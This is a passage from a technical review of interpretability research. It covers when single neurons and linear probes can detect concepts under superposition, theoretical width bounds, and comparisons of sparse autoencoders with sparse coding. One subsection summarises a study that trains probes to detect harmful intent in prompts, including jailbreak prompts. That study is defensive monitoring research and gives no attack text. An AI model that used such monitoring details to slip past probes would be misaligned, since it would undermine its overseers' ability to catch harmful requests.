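Earlier work on image networks found a similar gap. *Much Easier Said Than Done*, a 2022 paper by Hayne and colleagues, tested neurons that linear probes had identified as highly selective, meaning they respond much more to one class of image than to others. Removing these neurons reduced performance only slightly, and sometimes not at all. Across four networks, selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage from removing a group of neurons better than selectivity alone. This may be because a neuron passes on its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so a selective neuron that is rarely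 or weakly active has little influence.

### The case for studying neurons

Many researchers doubt that single neurons are reliable, so they use the directions learned by sparse autoencoders instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the field gave up on neurons too early. They searched Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, meaning small sets of units that are enough to carry out a task. The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

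To test a circuit C, they replaced the activations of all units outside it with their averages. They then measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the incorrect one:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the result for the intact model and m(∅) is the result when every unit is set to its average. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 does the task as well as the whole model. About 200 neurons came close to this, and replacing those neurons with their averages removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder directions needed about as many units.

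Part of the reason is that Arora and colleagues measured neurons inside the MLP layers, directly after the non-linear step. Earlier comparisons had used the layers' outputs, which mix the neurons together, and circuits built from those output coordinates needed about 100 times as many units. This supports the suspicion that BERT's output coordinates were a poor test of neurons. Arora and colleagues also used a better method for estimating each neuron's influence.

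In a second experiment, they asked the model 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" One neuron seemed to be involved in producing the name of a capital. They could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") in most of the questions by multiplying this neuron's activation by values between 0 and 2. For the Dallas question, they also picked out 23 neurons in six groups, with labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of five of the groups altered the top answer, and suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states.

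These results are good evidence that individual neurons can have a clear role in a computation, but much weaker evidence that neurons are good detectors. A circuit only has to work on the sentences in the task, so its neurons may respond to many other things in other text, as the compound-word neurons did. Even grammatical number, a simple concept with two values, took about 200 neurons. Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons for the Dallas question by hand from a set of 257 because their descriptions seemed meaningful.

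The two sides therefore disagree less than it first appears, because both find that concepts are concentrated in a small part of the layer, much more than they would be if their directions were random, as in the calculation above. Arora and colleagues suggest that newer architectures may encourage this concentration, so results from the older Pythia design might not carry over exactly to current models.

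### When to trust a single neuron

As with choosing a layer, the researcher should choose the neuron on one set of examples and score it on another. If the first set has 100 positives and 100 negatives, the best of 4,096 independent neurons unrelated to the concept would still have an AUC of about 0.65 on that set, on average. The most useful comparison is a full probe on the same layer. If the probe does no better than the neuron on varied test data, little of the concept's signal lies outside the neuron. Random directions give a lower baseline, which a meaningful neuron should clearly beat.

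The test data should also contain unrelated inputs at realistic rates. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of the tokens that activated it in the full text. The rest were section headings, which were too rare among the randomly sampled negatives to affect the score. Sampling negatives by type, with a separate group for headings, would have revealed the problem earlier.

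If a neuron activates on nearly all positives but also on many negatives, it may respond to a broader concept or to several unrelated ones. If it activates on few negatives but misses many positives, it may respond to a narrower concept than the label describes. Examining the misclassified examples often reveals which explanation is right. When Gurnee and colleagues probed for types of athlete, the neurons they found mostly responded to anything about the sport in question, but the one for ice hockey players seemed to respond to Canada.

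The strongest examples can be misleading, so it also helps to check inputs from the whole range of activations and from several datasets. A random sample is not enough, because if a neuron responds to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, a sample of a million tokens will miss it about nine times out of ten. Gurnee and colleagues studied a neuron that responded to "prime factors". When they searched ten billion tokens instead of 300 million, 16 of its top 20 examples were pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe". To test a supposed French neuron, they recommend looking at its strongest examples in datasets that should contain hardly any French.

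## How much overlap between concepts a linear probe can tolerate

A linear probe on the whole layer usually detects a concept better than the best single neuron does. But if a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, no set of linear probes can remove all the interference from other active concepts. How much interference a probe can tolerate depends on whether it must measure a concept or only detect it, and on whether it must work on every possible input or only most.

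### Measuring a concept and detecting it

The example from Shi and colleagues in which one neuron stores two concepts as h = f₁ − f₂ shows why the task matters. The concepts are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2. Its R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h. Writing v = p(1 − p) for the variance of each concept,

R² = Cov(f₁, h)² / (Var(f₁) × Var(h)) = v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2

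The result is the same for every p because half of the variance of h always comes from f₂. The table shows the results for p = 0.01.

| Active concepts | Probability | h | Estimate of f₁ | Is h above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0.01 | No |
| Only f₁ | 0.99% | 1 | 0.51 | Yes |
| Only f₂ | 0.99% | −1 | −0.49 | No |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0.01 | No |

The estimate is off by about a half whenever exactly one concept is active. These errors become rarer as p falls, but so does f₁, so the mean squared error remains half of f₁'s variance.

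A detector with its threshold at 0.5 fails only when both concepts are active, which happens with probability p². At p = 0.01, it detects 99% of the inputs that contain f₁, with no false positives.

R² also depends on the scale of the reading, which doesn't affect detection. If a researcher uses h as the estimate of f₁, with the best constant added, R² is 0. Halving h raises R² to 1/2, but a threshold of 0.25 on h/2 flags the same inputs as a threshold of 0.5 on h. Shi and colleagues generalize this to uncorrelated concepts with equal variance whose directions spread evenly over the layer. Readings along the storage directions then have m/d times the squared error of the best linear estimates. Those estimates are the same readings multiplied by d/m, so they don't improve detection.

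Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, make the same distinction for larger layers. When concepts outnumber neurons, linear readings can't reproduce all the values exactly, but comparing the readings with thresholds can identify every active concept. With three concepts in two neurons, for example, some readings were wrong by up to 1, yet a threshold of 0.25 correctly identified the active concepts when there were no more than two. A poor R² is therefore weak evidence that a concept is hard to detect.

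### Guarantees that cover every input

The detector for f₁ fails on one kind of input, which does little harm if such inputs are rare. Garg and colleagues study the stricter case in which no probe ever fails. At most k of the m concepts are active, each with a value between −1 and 1, and each probe's output must be within ε of its concept's value on every input of this kind.

They prove that O(k² log m) neurons are enough for this, which means some constant multiple of k² log m, where the constant depends on ε. They also prove a nearly matching lower bound: linear probes need at least a constant multiple of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons. Doubling m, the number of concepts stored, only adds a fixed amount to k² log m for a given k, while doubling k, the number active at once, multiplies it by about four.

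Non-linear decoders need far fewer neurons than linear probes when many concepts are active. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a small number of weighted sums. If only k of the m values are non-zero, O(k log(m/k)) neurons are enough to recover all of them exactly, by a classical result in this field. One suitable decoder picks the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the activations.

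In the layer with three concepts in two neurons, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) when concepts 1 and 2 are active. Adding the same amount t to all three concept values leaves the activations unchanged, because the three directions sum to zero. If values can't be negative, the lists of values that produce these activations are therefore (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t at least 0. The total is smallest at t = 0, which gives the correct list, (1, 1, 0).

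### Why linear probes need about k² neurons

The proof that O(k² log m) neurons are enough uses storage directions of length 1 and makes each one its own concept's probe. A probe then responds to its own concept with a weight of exactly 1. If the overlap |aᵢ·aⱼ| between every two directions is below ε/k, up to k other active concepts change a reading by less than

k × (ε/k) = ε

To find m directions with such small overlaps, Garg and colleagues set each coordinate to 1/√d or −1/√d at random. The overlap between two directions is then an average of d random signs, which is typically about 1/√d. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, limits the probability that an overlap exceeds μ to 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the probability that any overlap exceeds μ is below m² exp(−dμ²/2). Setting μ = ε/k and allowing a failure probability of δ gives

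d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The overlaps have to be k times smaller than ε, and making random overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many neurons.

The lower bound is harder to prove because storage directions can overlap heavily without causing interference, as with "cat" and "happy". Garg and colleagues therefore study the m × m table whose entries bᵢ·aⱼ measure how strongly probe i responds to concept j. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the table's rank (its number of independent rows) is at most d. Alon proved in 2003 that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must exceed ε/k in absolute value.

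A single entry of that size causes little error. But the same argument applies to any group of about m/(4k) concepts, so every such group contains a pair that interferes. Turán's theorem, a result about links between points in a network, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for some probe to respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k other concepts. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input with only k of those same-sign concepts active moves the probe's reading by more than ε.

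Detecting presence in every case costs about as much as measuring values. In Theorem 12 of Garg and colleagues' paper, concepts are simply present or absent, and each probe has its own threshold tᵢ. The requirement is that

bᵢ·h > tᵢ if and only if zᵢ = 1

on every input with at most k active concepts. For k below √m, this again takes at least a constant multiple of (k²/log k) log(m/k) neurons. Passing the reading through an increasing function, such as a sigmoid, doesn't help because it keeps the readings in the same order. The example of f₁ and f₂ doesn't contradict this theorem, since its detector fails when both concepts are active. Detection was easier than measurement there only because rare errors were acceptable.

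### Guarantees for typical inputs

There are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 active concepts from a million. A worst-case guarantee has to cover all of them, including any in which every active concept shifts a probe's reading in the same direction. On most inputs, the shifts have mixed signs and largely cancel. If each shift has size 1/√d, where d is the number of neurons, k active concepts can shift the reading by as much as k/√d but typically shift it by only about √(k/d). Keeping the typical shift below ε takes about k/ε² neurons, whereas keeping the worst-case shift below ε takes about k²/ε².

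Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a guarantee based on this cancellation. For any fixed set of at most k active concepts, random storage directions of length 1 and no noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

For a fixed ε and δ, this is O(k log m), so the number of neurons grows in proportion to k. Both results assume that the activations are a sum of storage directions, that the probes are linear, and that all m readings must be accurate. They differ in whether the directions or the active concepts are chosen first. Garg and colleagues need a single set of directions that works for every choice of k active concepts. Vompa fixes the active concepts first and then draws the directions at random, independently of the concepts' values, so the same directions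 may fail for a different set of active concepts.

A trained network has one set of directions and receives many inputs, so its users care about the share of inputs on which the readings fail. If the inputs don't depend on the directions, Vompa's result with δ = 0.01 implies that this share averages at most 1% across random layers. A particular layer could do worse, but at most one in ten random layers fails on 10% or more of inputs.

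Ivanitskiy and colleagues instead fix the directions and make the inputs random, which is closer to how people use a trained network. Each concept is active independently with probability k/m. If the directions spread evenly over the layer, the largest overlap is well below 1/log m, and k is well below d/log m, then comparing each reading with a suitable threshold identifies exactly the active concepts with high probability.

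They also derive an exact worst-case test for any given set of directions, with each concept read along its own storage direction. Thresholds work for every input with up to k active concepts if and only if, for every concept i,

P + N < |aᵢ|²

where P is the sum of the k largest positive overlaps with aᵢ and N is the sum of the sizes of the k − 1 largest negative ones. The reason is that P is the highest reading an input without concept i can produce, and |aᵢ|² − N is the lowest reading an input with it can produce. A threshold has to fit between them.

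Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the gap between worst and typical cases with 50 concepts in 25 neurons, arranged so that every overlap is either 1/7 or −1/7. With three active concepts, P + N is at most 3/7 + 2/7 = 5/7, so thresholds always work. With four, it can reach 4/7 + 3/7 = 1, so thresholds can fail. Yet in the paper's example, a threshold of 6/7 picks out exactly the six active concepts, twice the worst-case limit, because their contributions happen to cancel well enough.

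### What the formulas give in neurons

The table applies these formulas to a layer that stores a million concepts, with ε = 1/2, δ = 0.01 and no noise. If the error is below 1/2, a threshold of 1/2 separates present concepts from absent ones. The row for one named concept uses Vompa's argument for a single reading, so the factor m disappears.

| Guarantee | Sufficient width | Neurons for k = 100 | Largest k for 4,096 neurons |
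|---|---|---|---|
| All concepts on every input | (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m + ln(1/δ)) | 2.6 million | 3 |
| All concepts on a typical input | (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ) | 15,300 | 26 |
| One named concept on a typical input | (2k/ε²) ln(2/δ) | 4,200 | 96 |

These widths are sufficient, but smaller ones may also work. The worst-case width of 2.6 million neurons is more than necessary, because with a million, each concept could have its own neuron and there would be no interference. The random construction saves neurons only when concepts far outnumber neurons or when few concepts are active.

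Better arrangements of the directions would need fewer neurons, but this proof method requires every overlap to be below 0.005, which is impossible for a million directions in fewer than about 38,500 neurons. This limit follows from the same bound on total overlap that makes some interference unavoidable. Other linear probes might still succeed in a narrower layer. The lower bound for reading values by Garg and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because with k = 100 and ε = 1/2 it applies only to layers with more than 20 million concepts.

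In the worst case, the arrangement of the concept directions matters a great deal. If a million directions in 4,096 neurons could all overlap by the same minimal amount, as the 50 directions in 25 neurons do, the formula of Ivanitskiy and colleagues would allow 32 active concepts, whereas the random construction guarantees only three. But such perfectly regular arrangements exist only for certain numbers of neurons and concepts.

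The typical-case widths are also somewhat larger than necessary. Vompa ran simulations with up to 4,096 concepts, 512 neurons and 24 active concepts, with 40,000 trials per setting. A normal approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. In that approximation, interference from 100 concepts at full strength in a layer of 4,200 neurons has a standard deviation of √(100/4,200), or about 0.15. A reading is then off by more than 1/2 about 0.12% of the time, compared with the formula's limit of 1%. About 2,700 neurons would keep the failure rate at 1%.

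Even a low failure rate may be too high for a rare concept. About half of these errors are upward, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.06%. In the earlier example of a million messages, 100 of which contain the concept, this would cause about 600 false alarms. A researcher could avoid some of them by raising the threshold, but the probe would then miss more of the messages that contain the concept.

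Detecting weakly active concepts requires many more neurons. If a concept can be present with a value of only 0.2, a threshold halfway between that and zero leaves an error margin of 0.1. This is a fifth of the earlier margin, so the formulas require 25 times as many neurons. Noise also uses up part of the margin. Vompa's guarantee divides ε between interference and noise, and reserving half of it for noise quadruples the number of neurons required.

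### Why order-of-growth formulas are not widths

O(k log m) describes how the required width grows, but leaves out the constant factor and the base of the logarithm. With k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, k log m is about 1,400 using natural logarithms, 2,000 using base 2 and 600 using base 10, compared with the sufficient width of 15,300 in the table. For the worst case, k² log m is about 138,000 using natural logarithms, while the construction uses 2.6 million neurons.

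The accuracy requirement can also change the constant. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, studied probes that detect whether two concepts are both active, with one probe for every pair. They assumed random directions and random sets of active concepts. With every probe's threshold at the midpoint, the required width is close to 16k ln m if the expected number of errors must approach zero, and close to 8k ln m if all outputs must be correct with high probability. Optimising the threshold reduces these widths to 4k ln m and 2k ln m respectively.

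The expected number of errors is harder to control because a few inputs can each produce many errors. All four results are O(k log m), although the largest is eight times the smallest.

These constants apply only when ln k is negligible compared with ln m. With k = 100 and m = 1,000,000, ln k is a third of ln m, which is far from negligible. The expression 2k ln m then gives about 2,800 neurons. The fuller formula that it simplifies is

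k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

which gives about 20,600. This formula is itself an approximation for large k. A constant that is correct in the limit can therefore be wrong by a factor of seven at sizes that seem realistic.

The expressions k² log m for linear probes and k log(m/k) for non-linear decoders show that the worst-case disadvantage of linear probes grows with k. Most inputs are far from the worst case, so the expressions don't show that a non-linear decoder would detect a concept in a 4,096-neuron layer better than a linear probe does.

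### How trained networks differ from the theory

Training may produce directions that are worse or better for probes than random ones. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published matrices of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP layers of one model. For each matrix, they calculated how many concepts could be active before at least one became undetectable, in the worst case, by any linear probe with a threshold. All 40 reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active concepts than random matrices of the same shape.

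The cause seems to be what the models learned. Borobia and colleagues compared ten layers with the same layers of a randomly initialised copy, and autoencoders trained on the copy learned directions with nearly the minimum possible interference. However, the result concerns the worst input for the worst-placed concept, and the network may not use the directions an autoencoder learns. With the best linear probes, the average interference in the 40 matrices was only 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical minimum.

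The training objective can also make a large difference. Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks with up to 400 neurons per layer. Networks trained on the squared error guaranteed detection for only about one active concept. In networks trained on the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, the limit grew with width from about 4.5 to 10.5.

Concepts also occur together, which can stop their interference from cancelling. Suppose ten related concepts appear in the same text, and each overlaps with a probe by 0.06. If the overlaps have random signs, they typically shift the probe's reading by about 0.19. If the signs are all the same, the shift is 0.6, which is enough to cross a threshold of 1/2. Vompa's guarantee assumes that the concepts' values don't depend on their directions, but training can give related concepts similar directions because they occur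 together.

Overlap between concepts may help with familiar combinations, as when a mention of December correctly raises the probe's reading for Christmas. Vompa points out that a phrase like "Christmas in July" is different, because a decoder has to recover each concept without help from the concepts that usually appear with it.

A trained probe can do better than the probes in these constructions, which read along each concept's storage direction. With d neurons, a probe can be perpendicular to as many as d − 1 other storage directions, provided its own concept's direction isn't a linear combination of them. A probe on 4,096 neurons could therefore avoid interference from up to 4,095 other concepts. The layer could store a million more without affecting the probe, as long as they don't appear in the texts it classifies. However, a text on an unfamiliar subject may involve concepts that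 the probe wasn't trained to ignore.

Borobia and colleagues give a formula for how well the best linear probe can suppress all other concepts at once. If the probe gives its own concept a weight of 1, the smallest possible sum of its squared responses to the others is

1/ℓᵢ − 1, where ℓᵢ = aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ

The leverage of concept i, written ℓᵢ, measures how much of a dimension the concept has to itself, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Cat" and "happy" each have a leverage of 1 in their two-neuron layer, so linear probes can read them without interference even though their storage directions overlap. The three concepts in two neurons each have a leverage of 2/3, which leaves a sum of 0.5.

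The leverages of all the concepts add up to d if their directions span the whole layer. If a million concepts share 4,096 neurons equally, each has a leverage of about 0.004. With 100 of them active at random, the interference on the best probe has a standard deviation of about 0.16. For a concept with a leverage of 0.9, the standard deviation is only 0.003. At most about 4,550 concepts could have a leverage that high, so most would have a much lower one. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, the most important features had their own dimensions. If a language model also gives a dimension to a concept that matters for its predictions, a probe for that concept could be almost free of interference, even in a very crowded layer.

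### What the bounds leave undecided about a single probe

The lower bounds apply to a set of probes as a whole. If a layer is too narrow, at least one concept will be misread on at least one permitted input, but the theorem doesn't specify which concept or how often such an input occurs. Most of the other probes could still work very well. A probe can therefore score highly on one concept even when superposition is severe, and its score is weak evidence that other concepts are equally easy to read.

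A wide layer doesn't guarantee a good probe. The upper bounds show that suitable directions exist, or that random ones usually work, but training may have found less suitable ones. Researchers also don't know m and k for large language models, so it's hard to tell which side of a bound a layer is on. If a probe fails, comparing d with k² log m won't show whether the cause is interference, too few labels or probing the wrong token.

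A researcher can measure interference on a single probe without knowing m or k. They can add the concept to a text, changing as little else as possible, and record how much the probe's reading rises. They can then estimate how much other content moves the probe by taking the standard deviation of its readings over varied texts without the concept. If the rise is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.15, a threshold halfway up the rise is more than three standard deviations above the average reading for texts without the concept. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold is only one standard deviation above that average, and about 16% of those texts will cause false alarms if the readings are normally distributed.

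Even a small spread in a probe's readings can hide the combinations of concepts that cause the largest errors. A probe for Christmas may do well on random web pages but still flag a page about snow, shopping and December, because all three raise its reading. Researchers can test for this directly with texts that combine several related concepts but leave out the one the probe is meant to detect.

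## Whether separating the overlapping concepts first improves detection

Identifying the active concepts first, and then detecting Christmas from that list, might stop a Christmas probe from reacting to snow and shopping. A researcher learns a set of directions, called a dictionary, from unlabelled activations. They then rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few of these directions and train a small probe on the amount of each. If one direction matches the concept, its amount alone could detect the concept with little interference, and a few labelled examples might be enough to find that direction.

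### Sparse autoencoders and sparse coding

The usual tool for this is a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns an activation vector h into a code u, which has one number for each direction in the dictionary:

u = ReLU(E(h − b) + c)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, and b and c are learned constants. The decoder then reconstructs the activations as ĥ = Du + b, where the columns of D are the dictionary's directions. Researchers call the entries of u latents, and there are usually many more of them than neurons. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise the average of

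|h − ĥ|² + λ Σᵢ uᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, which pushes most of them to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Some versions drop the second term and keep only a fixed number of the largest latents.

Each latent in this formula is a weighted sum followed by a ReLU, so by itself it is a linear probe trained without labels. Vompa points out that such encoders remain subject to the limits on linear reading. A probe that combines many latents is less restricted, because it amounts to an MLP whose hidden layer was trained without labels.

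Sparse coding uses the same kind of dictionary but has no encoder. For each input, it searches for the code that minimises

½|h − b − Du|² + λ Σᵢ |uᵢ|

A common algorithm for this is FISTA. It starts with every amount at zero and adjusts them all to reduce the error between the reconstruction and the real activations. It then moves each amount slightly towards zero, setting the smallest ones to exactly zero, and repeats both steps, typically 100 to 300 times.

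The three concepts stored 120 degrees apart in two neurons show how repetition helps. Suppose concepts 1 and 2 are both active at full strength. A single pass along the storage directions recovers both at only half strength, as with red and green in the colour example. Sparse coding can correct these low values because a reconstruction based on them is too small. If the amounts can't be negative, the step size is suitable and the penalty is negligible, the amounts of concepts 1 and 2 rise from 0.33 to 0.56, 0.70 and 0.80 over the first four steps and then approach 1, while concept 3 stays at 0.

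Sparse coding needs a dictionary too. To learn one, researchers alternate between finding the best codes for the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to suit those codes.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether sparse autoencoders improve probes. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. Their main experiments used the last token's activations at layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 9B and published autoencoders with about 16,000 to a million latents. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a logistic regression on them.

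They compared the autoencoder probes with five methods that used the original activations: logistic regression, logistic regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, decision trees and an MLP. To keep luck from inflating the result, they selected the method with the highest AUC on validation data, both with and without autoencoder probes among the options, and checked whether including them improved the test AUC.

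With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the researcher would have picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test AUC would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected little benefit here, because a ready-made list of concepts is less useful when labels are plentiful. They therefore made the task harder in four ways.

| Condition | What they changed | Result |
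|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Imbalance | Positives made up 5% to 95% of examples | No meaningful average gain |
| Label noise | They flipped up to half of the training labels | No meaningful average gain over logistic regression |
| Shift | Test inputs in another language or altered in other ways (8 datasets) | Logistic regression generalised better |

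For the last two conditions, they compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data with wrong labels or unshifted inputs would be a poor guide for choosing between methods.

The result for shifted data is the most surprising, since a latent for the right concept should keep working when the surrounding text changes. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French translations, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The autoencoder had learned a narrower feature than the researchers wanted. Removing latents whose descriptions seemed irrelevant to the task raised the AUC on the shifted "living room" data by 0.024, which is small compared with the drop caused by the shift.

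An earlier study at Anthropic found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset. It compared probes that used each latent's maximum over all the tokens with baseline probes that used each neuron's maximum. Kantamneni and colleagues found that taking the maximum works much better for latents than for neurons. On 60 of their datasets, taking the maximum raised the share where autoencoder probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% once they added attention probes to the baselines, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

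They also compared eight autoencoder designs from 2023 and 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The follow-up post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that lower reconstruction loss may therefore be a poor guide to an autoencoder's usefulness.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar result on a task with more practical importance, detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on 4,046 examples, including harmful requests with jailbreaks and harmless prompts that contained harmful text, such as a request to count the words in it. The shifted test set used different prompt collections, jailbreaks and harmless tasks, such as finding synonyms for words in a harmful request.

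A linear probe on the original activations had an AUC of 1.0 on validation data and 0.999 on the shifted prompts. The best single autoencoder latent couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

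Some of the loss comes from the autoencoder's reconstruction. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the reconstruction ĥ instead of the original activation h, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on shifted ones. The reconstruction had apparently dropped information that mattered more for the shifted prompts.

Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few features, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not isolate it. The autoencoder may also have learned the relevant features badly or missed some. Finally, latents can represent accidental patterns, so a probe that uses only a few latents may still pick up those patterns. After this and other negative results, the researchers lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, though they kept the method for exploratory work.

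### Combinations missing from the training data

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) argue that such results are a reason to improve the dictionary rather than give up on separating concepts. They test what happens when familiar concepts appear in new combinations.

Their smallest example again stores three concepts in two neurons, this time along directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. Each active concept has a value between 0 and 1. In the training data, concept 2 appears with concept 1 or with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together. The task is to detect whether z₁, the value of concept 1, is above 0.5.

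A probe along (1, 0.58) does this perfectly on the training data. It is perpendicular to the storage direction of concept 2, so its reading is z₁ − z₃. In the training data, concept 3 lowers the reading only when concept 1 is absent, so it causes no errors. But when concepts 1 and 3 appear together, z₃ cancels some or all of z₁. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the probe misses three quarters of the positives, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 62.5%.

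No other linear probe solves the problem, because no direction in two dimensions can be perpendicular to both of the other concepts' directions and still detect the first. Sparse coding with the true dictionary can recover both values, since no other pair of concepts could have produced the same activations.

In the larger experiments, the training data also contain a shortcut. Concept 1 appears only with concepts from the first half of the list, while inputs without it can contain concepts from either half. A concept from the first half is therefore weak evidence that concept 1 is present, and one from the second half is strong evidence that it is absent. A probe improves its training score by using both clues, just as the probe for concept A relied on the co-occurring concept B. In the test data, concept 1 appears only with concepts from the second half, so both clues are misleading.

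Barin-Pacela and colleagues varied the number of concepts from 50 to 10,000, with about ten active at a time. Sparse coding with the true dictionary had an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations, regardless of the number of concepts. Sparse coding with a dictionary learned from the training data reached 0.92 for up to 500 concepts, compared with 0.83 for the linear probe, but the linear probe was more accurate when there were more concepts. Sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the linear probe at any number of concepts.

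This test is harder than detecting whether a concept is present, because concept 1 is active in every test example and the label depends on whether its value is above 0.5. The gap might therefore be smaller for a detector that only has to tell present from absent.

To find out why the autoencoders did badly, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept their dictionaries and replaced their encoders with sparse coding. This hardly helped, so they concluded that the main problem was the dictionary. With 5,000 concepts, neither the autoencoders nor learned sparse coding found the right directions. One autoencoder activated about 120 latents per input when ten concepts were active, and on average only about one of the 120 was correct.

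The reversal at larger sizes may be partly due to a shortage of data. The experiments that varied the number of concepts used 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 concepts and ten active at a time, each concept appears in about five examples, which is very little data for learning its direction. In a smaller experiment with 100 concepts in 47 neurons, increasing the number of examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the correlation between the recovered and true values from about 0.5 to 0.98.

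### Results on real activations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested the methods on activations from two language models. For each of eight text-classification datasets, they trained a logistic regression on each method's codes and another on the original activations. The table shows the test accuracy in percent for Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three random seeds. The sparse coding used a learned dictionary of 16,384 directions.

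| Dataset | Sparse coding | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professions in biographies, set 1 | 96.96 | 96.86 | 95.71 |
| Professions in biographies, set 2 | 95.53 | 95.28 | 93.55 |
| Professions in biographies, set 3 | 93.47 | 93.11 | 92.21 |
| Product reviews, category | 91.89 | 91.55 | 89.65 |
| Product reviews, sentiment | 96.97 | 96.80 | 95.45 |
| Programming language | 96.71 | 96.83 | 96.33 |
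| News topic | 94.93 | 94.55 | 94.62 |
| Language of parliamentary text | 99.87 | 99.94 | 99.50 |
| Mean | 95.79 | 95.62 | 94.63 |

Sparse coding beat the autoencoder on every dataset and the linear probe on six of the eight. But its average lead over the linear probe was only 0.17 points, or fewer than two texts in a thousand. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, sparse coding scored 92.38, and the other two both scored 92.21.

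Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets did not withhold any combinations of concepts, and note that no public benchmark for natural text does. The results show that sparse coding is practical on real activations and can match a linear probe, but they provide no evidence about the failure that the synthetic experiments were designed to expose.

### Good probes or poor dictionaries

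These experiments may mean that a linear probe is enough when researchers can name the concept and label examples of it. Rewriting the activations as latents can't add information about the concept, and can lose some if the reconstruction is imperfect. Training a probe can also find a direction that combines thousands of weak signals and avoids the interference most common in the training data. Harmful intent, for example, may depend on many features, in which case a probe on the whole layer would detect it better than a probe on a few latents.

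The other interpretation is that separating the concepts would help if the dictionaries were better. The accuracy of 0.97 with the true dictionary supports this, but only for artificial data in which activations are exact sums of a few random directions. Real activations may not have a single correct dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that probes might improve only slightly even with the model's true features.

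Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate from theory that storing a million concepts with 100 active at once takes about 920 neurons if the decoder is non-linear, but about 20,000 if it is linear. A typical layer of 4,096 neurons would then be wide enough only for the non-linear decoder. However, both figures come from order-of-growth formulas with the constants set to 1, and the linear figure covers the worst case, so they are weak evidence about ordinary text.

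Later work has produced better dictionaries, at least on artificial data. The method in *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse coding throughout training. After finding which directions are active, it recalculates their values without the sparsity penalty, which otherwise makes them too small. It also penalises directions that are active together and point in nearly the same way. In 16 artificial settings with 768 neurons and up to 12,288 concepts, the method recovered the true directions and values almost perfectly. It learned from a million examples, so each concept appeared thousands of times on average.

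Choi and colleagues' results also help explain why replacing the encoder did so little for Barin-Pacela and colleagues. Replacing it is useful only when the dictionary is good. With 3,072 concepts, a standard autoencoder learned a good dictionary, and replacing its encoder with sparse coding raised the correlation with the true values from 0.833 to 0.975. With 12,288 concepts, its dictionary was poor, and the same replacement raised the correlation only from 0.157 to 0.168.

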